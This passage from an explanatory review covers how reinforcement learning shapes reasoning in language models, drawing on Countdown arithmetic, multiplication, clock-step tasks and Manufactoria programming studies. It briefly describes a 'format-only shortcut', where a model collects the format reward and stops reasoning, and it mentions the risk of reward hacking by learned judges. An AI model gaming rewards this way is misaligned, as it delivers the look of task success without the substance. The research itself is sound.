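Before and after RL, the researchers measured how well each pattern worked by giving the model the beginning of an answer that followed the pattern and letting it write the rest. In both tasks, the model came to use its most successful pattern more often. In Easy Countdown, each pattern's success rate hardly changed, so the model improved mainly by choosing a good pattern more often.

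A model can become much more accurate just by using its better pattern more often. Suppose one pattern succeeds 70% of the time and the model uses it in 30% of its answers, while the pattern it uses in the rest succeeds 20% of the time. Its overall accuracy is 35%. If it later uses the better pattern in 95% of its answers, its accuracy rises to 67.5%, even though it has not improved at either pattern.

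Chen and colleagues also worked out how such a shift should unfold. They assumed that each pattern's success rate stays fixed and that training changes only how often the model uses it. In their simplified model, every pattern has a score that determines its share of the answers, and training changes the score at this rate:

rate = share × (success rate of the pattern − overall accuracy)

Training raises the scores of patterns that succeed more often than average, and it raises common ones faster because they appear in more rollouts. This can hold back the best pattern if it starts out rare. Suppose the best pattern succeeds 90% of the time but makes up only 5% of answers. A second pattern succeeds 60% of the time and makes up 70% of answers, and the remaining 25% of answers succeed 10% of the time. The overall accuracy is 49%. The best pattern's score rises at a rate of 0.05 × 0.41 = 0.021,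 and the second one's rises at 0.70 × 0.11 = 0.077, almost four times as fast. The second pattern's score begins to fall only when overall accuracy passes 60%.

If overall accuracy is already higher than the success rate of every pattern except the best, there is no such detour, and the best pattern takes over quickly. For the slow case, the theory gives an upper bound on training time. This bound can be enormous when the best pattern is very rare, but training may take less time. In Long Arithmetic, the researchers produced both a fast and a slow run by changing the mix of solution lengths used in SFT before RL. Gandhi and colleagues' priming may have worked in a similar way, by making a rare but successful pattern common enough for RL to strengthen.

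In this theory, the KL penalty does little to preserve variety. In the long run, each pattern's share is proportional to its starting share multiplied by e^(success rate ÷ β), where β is the weight of the penalty. With a β of 0.001, a common choice, if one pattern succeeds one percentage point more often than another, the ratio of its share to the other's grows by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

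The assumption that success rates are fixed fits Easy Countdown better than it fits some of the other tasks, and models can improve at the calculations themselves. The patterns also depend on how a language model grouped the answers, which Chen and colleagues list as a limitation.

### When two styles work equally well

A style can also become dominant without being better than the alternatives. Geodesic, a group that studies AI alignment, showed this in 2026 with a simulation published on the forum LessWrong. The simulated system chooses among three actions, two of which earn the same high reward, while the third earns less.

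Suppose the two good actions each earn a reward of 1 and have shares of 30% and 20%, while the third earns nothing. The average reward is 0.5, so by the same mathematics as above, the first action's score rises at a rate of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 and the second's at 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. The gap between them therefore widens, even though both actions are equally good.

That calculation uses exact averages, but real training samples a limited number of random rollouts. When the simulation started with equal shares for the two good actions, the first few draws often determined which one won. The outcome varied more with small batches and large updates. If one action was slightly better, it always won eventually in the exact calculation, but the other could stay ahead for a long time if it started out more common.

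Geodesic warns that none of this proves that language models behave the same way. The simulation has one task and three separate actions. In a language model, all answers depend on the same weights, so making one answer more likely can also change the probabilities of many others.

A second experiment in the Countdown blog post fits the simulation. The author first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 5,000 worked solutions and then ran the same GRPO. All the solutions followed a fixed template that gave the correct combination without trying any others. After GRPO, the model still used the template. On problems that need only + and −, it solved 71% on the first attempt, compared with 67% for the model trained without the fine-tuning, a difference that could be chance. Since the two models' styles earned about the same reward, RL had no strong tendency to replace one with the other.

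The two models' accuracy differed much more over ten attempts at each problem than on the first attempt. The model with the template gave only about two different answers per problem and solved 75% of the problems at least once. The other gave four to eight different answers and solved 94%.

A model that settles into one style can also lose some abilities it had before. In the run without the template, 22% of the original model's attempts at problems that need × or ÷ contained one of these operations, but by step 200 none did. The original model solved 13.5% of the three-number problems of this kind within ten attempts, and the trained model solved none.

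According to the blog post, this happened because almost every group of rollouts for such problems contained only wrong answers. That explains why the model didn't learn to multiply, but not why multiplication became rarer, since groups with equal rewards can't cause that. The decline more likely came from the addition and subtraction problems. Attempts to multiply there presumably failed more often than other attempts, so each update made × and ÷ a little less likely, even on the problems that needed them.

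## Which arithmetic skills are learned first?

An overall Countdown score can hide patterns of operations that a model fails to learn, so Park and colleagues tracked each pattern separately on their balanced dataset. Models learned some patterns much earlier than others with the same number of steps, and they learned solutions made of two equal halves first.

### Solutions as trees

To compare solutions, the researchers turned each one into an expression tree, a diagram of which numbers combine with which. In 8 + (2 × 9) ÷ 3, the first step multiplies 2 by 9 to get 18, the next divides 18 by 3 to get 6, and the last adds 6 to 8 to get 14. The last step is the root of the tree. One of its two branches is the number 8, and the other contains 2, 9 and 3.

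They then replaced the numbers with letters. In additions and multiplications, where order doesn't matter, they put the branch with more numbers first. The example becomes A × B ÷ C + D. Its shape is [3] + [1] because the last step adds a three-number branch and a one-number branch.

With four numbers, there are three kinds of shape:

- **Balanced:** (5 + 3) × (4 − 1) = 24. Each branch has two numbers, and the model can work out the 8 and the 3 independently.
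- **Left-heavy:** (8 + 1 − 3) × 4 = 24. The three-number branch comes first.
- **Right-heavy:** 6 ÷ (1 − 3 ÷ 4) = 24. The three-number branch comes last. Here 3 ÷ 4 is ¾, the bracket comes to ¼, and 6 ÷ ¼ is 24.

Only patterns with subtraction or division at the root can be right-heavy, because the researchers reordered all the others. Balanced trees are also shallower, with two levels of operations, the same as a three-number problem. The other two shapes have three levels.

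### Longer problems

A problem can be new to a model because it has more numbers than the training problems or because it needs an unfamiliar pattern. Park and colleagues call success on the first kind "length generalization" and success on the second "compositional generalization". Many studies can't distinguish the two. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, for example, a skill is predicting what a function does to a string of text. Composition means applying one function after another, so a harder composition is always a longer chain.

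Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights (1.5B, 3B and 7B) on problems with three and four numbers, using GRPO. Training took 1,635 updates. The tests included five- and six-number problems, which never appeared in training. The 1.5B model had these results at the end:

| Numbers in the problem | Average accuracy | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83% | 94% |
| 5 | 36% | 68% |
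| 6 | about 10% | 41% |

(The six-number pass@32 was 36% in an earlier version of the paper, which used a different set of test problems.)

Before training, the model's pass@32 on five-number problems was only 2%, so it learned something that carries over to longer problems. Larger models did little better, with the 7B model reaching 75% on five numbers and 45% on six. Some decline with length is unavoidable, since four numbers allow at most 2,304 different expressions and five allow almost 67,000.

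The model's ability was also very uneven across five-number problems. It solved 13% of them in all 32 attempts and about a third in none. If its 36% success rate had applied equally to every problem, it would have solved nearly all of them at least once and almost none every time. The untrained model's successes were spread more evenly, roughly as random guessing would produce. It solved three-number problems 2% of the time, which would give a pass@32 of 48% if all problems were equally hard, and its actual pass@32 was 42%.

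### Writing a pattern and using it well

Park and colleagues used two measurements to see which problems the model had learned to solve. Pattern coverage is the share of all possible patterns that a model writes at least once as a final answer during a test. Per-pattern precision is the share of a model's answers with a given pattern that are correct. If a model gives 50 answers of the form A ÷ B + C and 40 are right, its precision for that pattern is 80%. They counted a pattern as reliable if its precision was at least 80%, and their main findings were the same with thresholds of 70% and 90%.

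The 1.5B model soon wrote most five-number patterns at least once, but it took much longer to use them reliably. High coverage is easy to reach because the five-number test had ten problems for each of 558 patterns, and with 32 answers per problem, a model has almost 180,000 chances to write each pattern once. Coverage therefore doesn't show whether a model can use a pattern when a problem needs it.

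Precision is more informative but can also mislead, because it groups wrong answers by the pattern the model wrote rather than the pattern the problem needed. A model that used a difficult pattern twice and was right both times would score 100%, even if it failed hundreds of problems that required the pattern.

On both measures, balanced four-number patterns came first, left-heavy ones second and right-heavy ones last. The order was the same for five-number problems, in the other Qwen2.5 runs and in a newer model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, which used an artificial language of symbol-rewriting rules, also describes RL building up composed strategies in phases.

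Balanced patterns remained the easiest and right-heavy ones the hardest when the researchers sorted the patterns with rules that favour right-heavy forms, and when they used the expressions exactly as the model wrote them. They ran these checks because their original rules favour left-heavy forms, which could have produced the order. The result was also the same when they left out the 15 patterns with fewer training examples than the rest.

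### Does planning ahead explain the order?

Park and colleagues think right-heavy patterns are hard because a language model writes from left to right. To write 6 ÷ (1 − 3 ÷ 4), it has to commit to dividing 6 before it has written the three-number expression to divide by. With (8 + 1 − 3) × 4, it can write the three-number expression first and then choose what to do with the result. They call this the lookahead bottleneck.

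If they are right, right-heavy patterns should have lower precision than left-heavy ones, which are just as deep. The table shows the average precision for four-number patterns with subtraction or division at the root.

| Root operation | Shape | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | Balanced | 92% | 89% | 90% |
| Subtraction | Left-heavy | 81% | 78% | 84% |
| Subtraction | Right-heavy | 73% | 76% | 86% |
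| Division | Balanced | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| Division | Left-heavy | 77% | 77% | 83% |
| Division | Right-heavy | 61% | 76% | 80% |

Balanced patterns do best in every column. The results for right-heavy patterns are less consistent. For division, right-heavy patterns score 16 points below left-heavy ones in the 1.5B model, but only 1 point below in the 3B model and 3 points below in the 7B model. For subtraction, they score 8 points below left-heavy patterns in the 1.5B model and 2 points below in the 3B model, but score higher in the 7B model.

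Most of these gaps are also small compared with the differences between runs. The 7B model's precision on right-heavy division had a standard deviation of 17 points across three runs. The 1.5B model's standard deviations for division were only 3 and 5 points, so its 16-point gap is the clearest evidence for a penalty, although it comes from just two runs.

The 7B figures come from the checkpoints just before the training reward began to fall. By the end of training, the 7B model's precision was 82% on right-heavy subtraction and 72% on left-heavy. So the table supports a lasting advantage for balanced patterns, perhaps only because they are shallower. It supports a lookahead bottleneck mainly in the smallest model.

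Some right-heavy divisions may also be difficult because they need an intermediate fraction, such as the ¼ in the example, and models may be worse at fractions. A chain of thought should let a model avoid the bottleneck by working out that 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75, 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 and 6 ÷ 0.25 = 24 before it writes the whole expression. The bottleneck should therefore be worst for a model that tries whole expressions one after another, as the untrained Qwen models tended to do.

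Park and colleagues also tested their explanation with prefix notation, which puts each operation before the numbers or expressions it combines. For example, (8 + 1 − 3) × 4 becomes × − + 8 1 3 4, so the model has to choose the root operation first for every shape. If early commitment causes the difficulty, left-heavy patterns should lose much of their advantage. They report that the results support their hypothesis.

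### Imitation leads to a different order

The order could also come from the task itself, if right-heavy patterns are harder to learn by any method. To check this, Park and colleagues trained two versions of the 1.5B model by SFT on correct solutions. One learned to give the answer immediately, and the other learned to write a chain of thought that tried random expressions, marked each as incorrect, and ended with the right one.

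Both versions were much less accurate than the model trained with RL. On four-number problems, the version that answered immediately averaged 38% accuracy and the version with random attempts averaged 3%, compared with 83% after RL. On five-number problems, the first reached 9% and the second practically 0%. The random attempts may have been poor examples to imitate, since they didn't show how to choose the next expression.

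The version that answered immediately learned almost no four-number patterns to the 80% threshold, so the researchers lowered it to 50%. By that measure, it learned right-heavy patterns best, left-heavy ones second and balanced ones worst, the reverse of the order under RL. (The inequality signs in the paper's text are ambiguous, but a figure caption clarifies the order.) Its coverage of five-number patterns still followed the usual order, with balanced patterns ahead.

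Park and colleagues conclude that the order in which skills are learned under RL comes from the training method, not the task. The result also makes left-to-right writing less likely to be the whole explanation, because right-heavy patterns should have been especially hard for this model, which had no chain of thought in which to plan.

A more likely explanation is that the model rarely writes right-heavy expressions at first, and RL strengthens rare patterns slowly, as described earlier. In SFT, the balanced dataset includes nearly every pattern equally often, whether or not the model would have tried it. This would explain why right-heavy patterns lose their disadvantage under SFT, but not why they overtake the others. The comparison also uses only one SFT run of each version.

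### Patterns missing from training

To test compositional generalization, the researchers removed the pattern A ÷ B + C from the training data, along with 14 related four-number patterns. Six of these, such as A ÷ B + C + D, contain A ÷ B + C. The other eight reduce to it after one step. For instance, A ÷ (B + C) + D has the form A ÷ B + C once the model has added B and C.

The 1.5B model learned to use the missing patterns anyway. The three-number pattern appeared first and the four-number patterns followed, as one would expect if the model built the longer ones from the shorter one. The untrained model could already write all of these patterns but very rarely did so on problems that needed them, even with 512 times the training budget. (A later section covers whether such a skill counts as new.)

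This is a fairly mild test of composition, because the model still practised A ÷ B − C and A × B + C, which each differ from the missing pattern, A ÷ B + C, by one operation. The test also depends on how thoroughly the researchers removed the missing pattern. The verifier accepts any valid solution, so the model could still be rewarded for using A ÷ B + C on training problems made from other patterns, when that pattern also solves them.

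In a broader test, the models trained on a random half of the patterns. The 1.5B model then averaged nearly 70% on four-number problems. It never wrote 4% of the patterns and always got another 4% wrong. Even if all of these were in the unseen half, the model used 84% of that half correctly at least once. The 3B model failed on fewer patterns.

### The format-only shortcut

Many of the small models came close to learning nothing. Each answer received a reward of 0.1 for the right format and another 0.9 if it was correct. The 1.5B model was initially correct 2% of the time on three-number problems, so correctness added an average of only 0.018 per answer on those problems and even less on four-number problems. The model could get far more reward by reliably using the right format.

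In the runs Park and colleagues describe, the model first learned the format, then stopped writing a chain of thought and just guessed an expression, so its answers became much shorter. The researchers call this the format-only shortcut. In some runs, but not all, the model later began to write a chain of thought again and its reward rose.

Larger groups of rollouts at the start made escape more likely. The researchers normally used four rollouts per problem, but started with 16 for the 1.5B model and eight for the 3B model, then returned to four once the reasoning came back. At a 2% success rate, going from four rollouts to 16 raises the chance of at least one correct answer in the group from 8% to 28%. Using large groups for the whole run gave slightly worse final results.

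The choice of training problems also mattered. The researchers ran the 1.5B model three times on each of several subsets of the patterns, always starting with the larger groups:

| Training problems | Runs that escaped the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Three numbers only | 0 of 3 |
| Four numbers only | 3 of 3 |
| No right-heavy subtraction or division | 0 of 3 |
| Random 30% of patterns | 1 of 3 |
| Random 40% of patterns | 2 of 3 |
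| Random 50% of patterns | 3 of 3 |

Training on the easiest problems failed, which is surprising because they might be expected to supply the first successes. The model succeeded without them when it trained only on four-number problems. Park and colleagues suggest that the model needs rollouts that are both varied and well rewarded to change its approach, and that hard patterns produce them. Three runs per row are too few to rule out luck, especially in the middle rows.

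Most of these runs left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Adding it lowered the 1.5B model's final average accuracy on four-number problems from 85% to 60%, but barely changed the 3B model's. The division magnifies a small format reward when nearly every answer is wrong. Negative advantages then push down the probability of every token in an answer, including the one that ends it, so the answers grow longer without getting better.

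PPO, tested in one run per model size, didn't stop the 1.5B model from using the shortcut. It made the larger models more consistent but narrower. The 3B model solved slightly more problems on all 32 attempts than with GRPO, but its pass@32 fell from 95% to 90%. With PPO, there were also more patterns that the model never wrote and more that it always got right.

Llama models from 1B to 8B learned the same shortcut. Even those that stopped using it mostly guessed one expression and filled the rest of the answer with repetition or gibberish. But after a short round of SFT to teach the format, Llama-3.2-3B learned the patterns in the same order as Qwen.

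Park and colleagues discarded unstable runs, which left two of three for the 1.5B and 3B models, and they did only one run per model on six-number problems. The results therefore show the order in which models learn skills when training works, but not how often it works. They also come from one task, apart from a preliminary study of formal theorem proving.

### A small model that stops at multiplication

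How hard a solution is to learn depends on its operations as well as its shape. In the 1.5B model, patterns with division at the root had an average precision of 75%, compared with 86% for addition and 90% for multiplication. In a smaller model, the choice of operations seems to matter more than the shape.

*Where RLOO Stops on Countdown*, a Stanford course project by Gupta, trained a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters on three- and four-number Countdown problems. The model first learned from worked solutions and then received 100 updates of RLOO, an algorithm that compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the other rollouts in its group. On 50 test problems, it was right in 56% of single attempts and solved 76% of the problems at least once in 64 attempts.

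Gupta then varied the training in four ways, such as starting with easier problems or penalising answers that the verifier couldn't parse. None of the changes improved accuracy on the first attempt. Eleven problems remained unsolved after 320 attempts, 64 from each of the five versions of the model. A program that listed every possible expression showed that all 11 require × or ÷. Of the 23 problems that every version solved at least half the time, 22 have a solution that uses only + and −.

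One unsolved problem was to make 44 from 2, 4 and 26. The answer is 2 × (26 − 4). Addition and subtraction alone cannot reach 44, because the numbers add up to only 32. In 89 readable attempts, the model never tried multiplication or division.

On other problems, the model found the right division but couldn't complete the solution. To make 82 from 1, 39, 78 and 83, one can divide 78 by 39 to get 2 and then calculate 83 + 1 − 2. The model found the 2 but then added or subtracted wrongly and got 80 or 84. This solution is balanced by Park and colleagues' rules, so its shape should have made it one of the easier ones. Another unsolved problem, 39 − 96 ÷ (32 − 28) = 15, is right-heavy.

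Gupta also fine-tuned the model on 4,012 of its own correct answers that used × or ÷. The share of correct answers with these operations rose only from 11.2% to 13.3%, and the 11 problems remained unsolved. Gupta concludes that the model has reached the limit of its ability and can't combine multiplication or division with other steps as these problems require.

The evidence for a fixed limit is fairly weak, because it comes from one model and 11 problems. The unsolved problems were also hard to solve by chance, since they had an average of eight valid solutions, compared with 111 for the four-number problems that every version solved.

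Park and colleagues' 1.5B model did learn patterns with × and ÷, but it was three times as large as the 0.5B model and trained on balanced data for 16 times as many updates. Size alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since the 3B model in the Countdown blog post also stopped using × and ÷ during training. Training the 0.5B model on the balanced data would show whether it can learn these patterns with more practice.

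## Why does learning stall and then jump?

A flat score can mean that a model has reached its limit, as Gupta concluded about the 0.5B model, or that it hasn't trained long enough. The two cases look the same until the score rises. In some runs, the model has almost no success for hundreds of updates, and then its score climbs quickly to nearly 100%.

### One reward for a long calculation

When a verifier checks only the final answer, a rollout with one mistake gets the same reward as a rollout with forty. Suppose a model gets each step of a calculation right half the time, and any mistake makes the final answer wrong. It solves a five-step problem in 3.1% of its attempts, which gives RL enough successes to reinforce. It solves a 45-step problem about once in 35 trillion attempts. At 512 rollouts per update, the first success would take about 69 billion updates.

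Getting somewhat better at each step doesn't help either. Even if the model improved enough to get each step right 60% of the time, it would solve a 45-step problem only about once in 10 billion attempts. Practically every group of rollouts would contain only wrong answers, so GRPO would have no differences in reward to learn from.

If the answer has few possible values, the model also earns some rewards by luck. A random guess at a number from 1 to 96 is right about 1% of the time. But these rewards reinforce whatever the model happened to write before the guess, so on average they teach it almost nothing about the steps.

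### How strong is the learning signal?

In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (February 2026, revised June), Huang, Wen and colleagues worked out how the learning signal depends on a problem's length.

In this task, a model follows a list of instructions that move it around a circle of 96 positions, like the hand of a clock. For example, if it starts at position 10 and the instructions are +30, +80 and +5, it moves to 40, then past the top to 24, then to 29. A problem of L steps has L instructions, and the reward is 1 if the final position is right and 0 otherwise.

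The hard part is finding the right instruction at each step. Every instruction and every step of the answer has a label, and the model has to learn the fixed rule that pairs these labels. The model is a one-layer transformer, a minimal version of the design behind most language models. One part of it can already carry out a single instruction almost perfectly. Training with REINFORCE changes only the other part, called attention, which determines how much weight each instruction gets at a given step and starts by weighting them all equally. So the model starts with the basic skill and only has to learn how to compose it.

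Huang and colleagues describe the model's reliability at each step by a margin, Δ. This is the probability of the right next position minus the probability of any one position that none of the instructions leads to. It is near 0 when the model is guessing and near 1 when it is almost always right. They proved that, under certain conditions, the push that training gives the attention weights is proportional to

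Δ^L × (1 − Δ)

Ignoring lucky guesses, Δ^L is roughly the model's success rate, so training changes the model very little while successes are rare. The factor 1 − Δ shrinks as the model has fewer mistakes left to correct.

With Δ = 0.5, the formula gives about 0.016 for a five-step problem and about 10⁻¹⁴ for a 45-step problem. Raising Δ to 0.95 brings the 45-step value up to about 0.005, roughly a third of the five-step value at Δ = 0.5. The signal is strongest at Δ = L ÷ (L + 1), which is the middle of the edge of competence in this simple setting. At that point, the model solves about 40% of problems if they have five steps and 37% if they have 45.

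These examples use the same Δ for both lengths, which makes long problems look easier than they are. In the paper, Δ depends on L because the model divides its attention among all the instructions. If the right instruction gets 20 times the weight of each other instruction, it receives 83% of the attention when there are five instructions but only 31% when there are 45.

SFT avoids this problem because it supplies the correct position after every step, so the model gets feedback on step 40 even if it would have gone wrong at step 2. Huang and colleagues proved that SFT can learn problems much longer than those on which RL stalls when it rewards only the final answer.

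### Close steps and wide gaps

Training sets usually mix easy and hard problems. In this theory, problems of every length use the same attention weights, so practice on short problems also makes the steps of long ones more reliable. The table shows success rates computed as Δ^L, again assuming the same Δ for every length and no lucky guesses.

| Δ | 5 steps | 15 steps | 45 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
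| 0.5 | 3% | 0.003% | practically 0% |
| 0.8 | 33% | 4% | 0.004% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 21% | 0.9% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 46% | 10% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 86% | 64% |

Someone who watched only the last column would see a plateau and then a jump, although the individual steps improved all along. Some of the suddenness therefore comes from the all-or-nothing score. (A later section covers what this means for forecasting dangerous abilities.)

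The gaps in difficulty between training problems determine how long the plateau lasts. Suppose the training set contains only 5-step and 45-step problems. As the model masters the 5-step problems, they contribute less to learning, while the 45-step problems still contribute almost nothing, so the model improves very slowly. If the set also contains 15-step problems, the model already solves 21% of them when it solves 59% of the 5-step problems. It can then learn from the 15-step problems before it stops learning from the 5-step ones, and this prepares it for the 45-step problems. Huang and colleagues call this a relay. The resulting order from easy to hard is an "implicit curriculum", since nobody has to schedule it.

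In their theorems, the plateau runs from when the model reaches 99% success at one length until it reaches 1% at the next. Its duration grows as a power of the number of possible positions, and that power is smaller with close spacing than with wide gaps. In both cases, the rise from 1% to 99% is quick once it starts.

The proofs describe what happens as the number of positions goes to infinity, so they give no cut-off between a narrow gap and a wide one. They also use exact averages over all possible rollouts. A real run samples a limited number of rollouts, and the random differences between them would hide a signal of 10⁻¹⁴.

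The researchers then tested the theory on a small network and the 96-position clock. When they trained the network on one length at a time, it learned 5-step problems almost perfectly but barely improved on problems with 15 or 45 steps. Training on a mixture of 5, 15 and 45 steps shortened the plateaus. With a mixture of 5 and 35 steps, success on the longer problems stayed near zero for the whole run.

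This isn't a direct test of the theorems, because they assume a non-abelian group, a set of operations in which order can matter, such as the turns of a Rubik's Cube. The clock is a cyclic group, in which +5 then +20 gives the same result as +20 then +5, so a rollout can use the right instructions in the wrong order and still earn the reward. Huang and colleagues expected this to have a mild effect on problems of at least five steps. That seems right for long problems, since a model picking instructions at random would use all 15 exactly once in only about three rollouts per million. With five instructions, it would do so in 3.8% of rollouts, nearly always in the wrong order, so the shortcut could affect early training on the shortest problems.

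### Multiplication with more and more digits

Huang and colleagues also trained two language models to multiply pairs of N-digit numbers. They used GRPO with eight rollouts per problem, no KL penalty and a reward only for the exact product. Each run lasted 1,000 updates, and every 25 updates they tested the model on 200 problems of each length.

The first experiments used numbers of a single length in each training run. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct passed 90% accuracy within 100 updates in separate runs on three-digit and four-digit numbers. On five-digit numbers, its accuracy stayed at zero for all 1,000 updates. Qwen3-4B-Base learned four, five and six digits, and its skill carried over to numbers with up to nine digits.

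One extra digit makes a surprisingly large difference. Going from four digits to five only raises the number of single-digit products from 16 to 25. If every product were equally reliable and nothing else went wrong, a 1% success rate on four digits would imply about 0.075% on five. About one group of eight rollouts in 170 would then contain a success, which should happen many times in 1,000 updates. Perhaps the smaller model had another difficulty with five digits, such as keeping track of more partial results.

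The mixed runs show what the intermediate lengths contribute:

| Model | Close spacing | Wide gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 digits | 3, 6 and 9 digits |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 4, 6 and 10 digits | 4, 10 and 18 digits |

When the problem lengths were closely spaced, the models learned them one after another, each soon after the previous one had improved substantially, and made some progress even on the longest. So the smaller model, which learned nothing from five-digit problems alone, could learn them as part of a mixture. More practice on long problems can't explain this, because nine-digit problems made up only a seventh of the smaller model's closely spaced mixture but a third of the widely spaced one.

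When the gaps were wide, the middle length improved only after a long plateau, and the longest stayed at zero until training stopped. Huang and colleagues present this as support for their theorem, in which every plateau eventually ends. The middle length is better evidence than the longest, because its plateau did end. We can't tell whether the longest length would have improved with more training.

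It is also hard to predict which gaps will be wide. Going from six digits to nine multiplies the number of single-digit products by 2.25, and going from six to ten multiplies it by 2.8. Yet the six-to-nine gap is in the smaller model's wide mixture, while the six-to-ten gap is in the larger model's close one. A gap that one model can cross may be too wide for another, so researchers have to find out by experiment.

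Huang and colleagues note that their theory covers only one kind of difficulty, the number of steps. Harder problems may also require rarer skills, or planning and search, as in Countdown. Training on only the easiest Countdown problems left Park and colleagues' 1.5B model stuck in the format-only shortcut described earlier.

### Jumps in programming tasks

The clearest jumps come from programming. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses an invented programming language based on the browser game Manufactoria, in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. In one family of problems, called HAS, the program must accept a robot only if its tape contains a particular sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

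Before training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these problems, even with 128 attempts at each. GRPO with a reward only for perfect programs got nowhere. The researchers then rewarded the model for the share of test cases that its program passed. After about 100 steps this reward stopped rising, and fewer than 1% of the programs were perfect. At that point, they switched back to the all-or-nothing reward. For another 450 steps or so, the success rate stayed under 1%. Then it jumped, and the trained model eventually solved the whole family. (The next section covers whether such a skill is new.)

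A run of 1,000 steps took about three days on 16 high-end graphics processors. A researcher who gave up after 500 steps would have concluded that the method didn't work.

Sun and colleagues also saw jumps with Nemotron-14B, a larger model from another developer, and on other tasks. In one task, Qwen had to write programs that predict the path of a bouncing object. Its success rate stayed close to zero until about step 200, then jumped to around 70%. This run used the all-or-nothing reward from the start because the untrained model could already solve some of the problems.

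Some researchers call these jumps grokking. In the experiments that introduced the term, a network memorised its training problems and only much later learned to solve new ones. In these RL runs, by contrast, the model can't solve even the training problems until the jump.

The curves resemble those in Huang and colleagues' theory, but the cause may be different. The HAS run had no range of shorter and longer problems during its plateau, but it did have rare successes. Each step used 768 rollouts, so a success rate of 0.5% would supply about four correct programs per step. As with the reasoning styles described earlier, RL strengthens a rare strategy slowly and a common one quickly. If a strategy always works and everything else fails, the simplified formula there gives a rate of about 0.01 when the strategy makes up 1% of answers, and 0.25 when it makes up half. Training therefore speeds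 up as the strategy spreads, which is enough to produce a plateau and a jump. Since both explanations fit the shape of the curve, we can't use the shape alone to decide between them.

### Easier problems of the right kind

Mixing easier and harder problems is the best-supported way to shorten a plateau. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a model on a path-finding task that it never solved at first. They tried methods that reward intermediate progress, encourage more varied answers or work out which steps deserve credit, but none helped while the model never found a correct answer. Adding easier examples to the training set helped without any change to the algorithm.

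Easier problems have to train a skill that the hard ones need. Sun and colleagues tried to prepare their model for HAS with other Manufactoria families instead of partial rewards. The model trained on basic families and then on one of two intermediate families, which were about equally difficult. When the intermediate task was to check whether a whole tape matched a pattern, the model went on to master HAS almost completely. When the task was to treat the tape as a binary number and check whether that number was large enough, its success rate on HAS stayed low. The first family was better preparation because HAS also involves finding patterns.

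This is easier to arrange in arithmetic than in most fields, because a three-digit multiplication uses the same method as a nine-digit one.

### Finer rewards

Partial credit helped on HAS because a program that passes more tests is often closer to a correct one. It also works outside invented puzzles. *T1* (2026) trained an agent to carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. Many tasks were so difficult that every attempt earned zero under an all-or-nothing reward. *T1* instead rewarded the number of checks each attempt passed, so the model could learn from tasks it couldn't yet complete.

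But partial credit can stop helping before the model has learned the task. On PREPEND, a harder Manufactoria family in which the program must add colours to the front of the tape, the share of passed tests rose modestly and then levelled off, and the model never wrote a perfect program. Together with the failures Prakash and Buvanesh reported, this suggests that partial credit works only when the model can improve a partly correct answer into a complete one in small steps.

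Rewarding a model for each correct digit of a product would teach it something, but the model could get stuck at estimating. For example, 347 × 285 is 98,895. The last digit depends only on 7 × 5, and rounding the problem to 350 × 280 gives the first two digits, so the model could be rewarded for three of the five digits without doing the full multiplication.

Rewarding each correct step of the working would be closer to what researchers want, but then something has to judge the steps. This is usually another neural network, which brings back the risk of reward hacking. *VeriGate* (2026) describes rewards for the final answer as more reliable but less frequent.

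Sun and colleagues also saved the model's correct answers and added up to three of them to later groups for the same problem. The jump came earlier, but the model then improved more slowly than with ordinary GRPO. Showing the model which tests it had failed and letting it continue its answer also brought the jump forward, but made training less stable.

### Critical tokens in addition

A KL penalty can prolong a plateau by holding the model to a habit that no longer works. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) showed this in *Ignore the KL Penalty!* with a GPT-2 model of 85 million parameters. They trained it from scratch to add numbers of up to N digits, using a fixed format for the intermediate steps, and then used RL to teach it to add slightly longer numbers.

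The untrained habit shows up at a few points in the working, where the model has to copy out the digits of both numbers, for example as [1,3,8,1]. A model that has only seen numbers of up to three digits may close the bracket after the third digit instead of writing another comma, or it may skip a digit. After such a mistake, the answer was always wrong. Vassoyan and colleagues call these points critical tokens, and the model was much less certain at them than in the rest of the working.

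The usual KL penalty applies to every token, so it pulls the model back towards the old habit even where the habit causes the error. Vassoyan and colleagues multiplied the penalty on each token by

certainty^β

Certainty runs from 0, when the original model gives every possible next token the same probability, to 1, when it gives all the probability to one token. The main experiment sets β to 150. At a certainty of 0.9999, the penalty keeps 98.5% of its strength. For a model trained on up to seven digits, certainty was about 0.13 lower at the critical tokens than elsewhere. If it was close to 1 elsewhere, the penalty at the critical tokens falls to about a billionth of its normal strength. The model can then change its predictions at those tokens while staying close to its original behaviour elsewhere.

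The seven-digit model started out adding two eight-digit numbers correctly 49% of the time. It learned eight-digit addition better with the modified penalty than with the standard one. Its chance of writing the correct critical tokens also rose steadily with the modified penalty, but often fell back with the standard one. In a separate comparison with nine runs per setting, the advantage was small and the margins of error were wide. Values of β from 10 to 500 worked, but performance collapsed at 10,000.

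For many current experiments, the simpler solution is to leave out the KL penalty. Huang and colleagues left it out of their multiplication runs, as did Sun and colleagues, so it can't explain the plateaus in those runs. Vassoyan and colleagues compared their version of the penalty with the standard one, but not with a run that had no penalty.

The researchers also found that more preparation doesn't always speed up learning. Models trained on numbers of up to 9, 11 or 13 digits before RL started better at longer numbers than the seven-digit model, but tended to plateau during RL. They suggest that these models made too few early mistakes to explore much. The models' remaining errors, mostly in copying, also had less in common with one another, so correcting one kind helped less with the others.

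### When the right step pays off

All these remedies assume that rewards, once they arrive, push the model in the right direction. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, worked out when this is true. As in Huang and colleagues' theory, the model already has the basic skills and has to choose the right one at each step. For each choice, they compare two probabilities:

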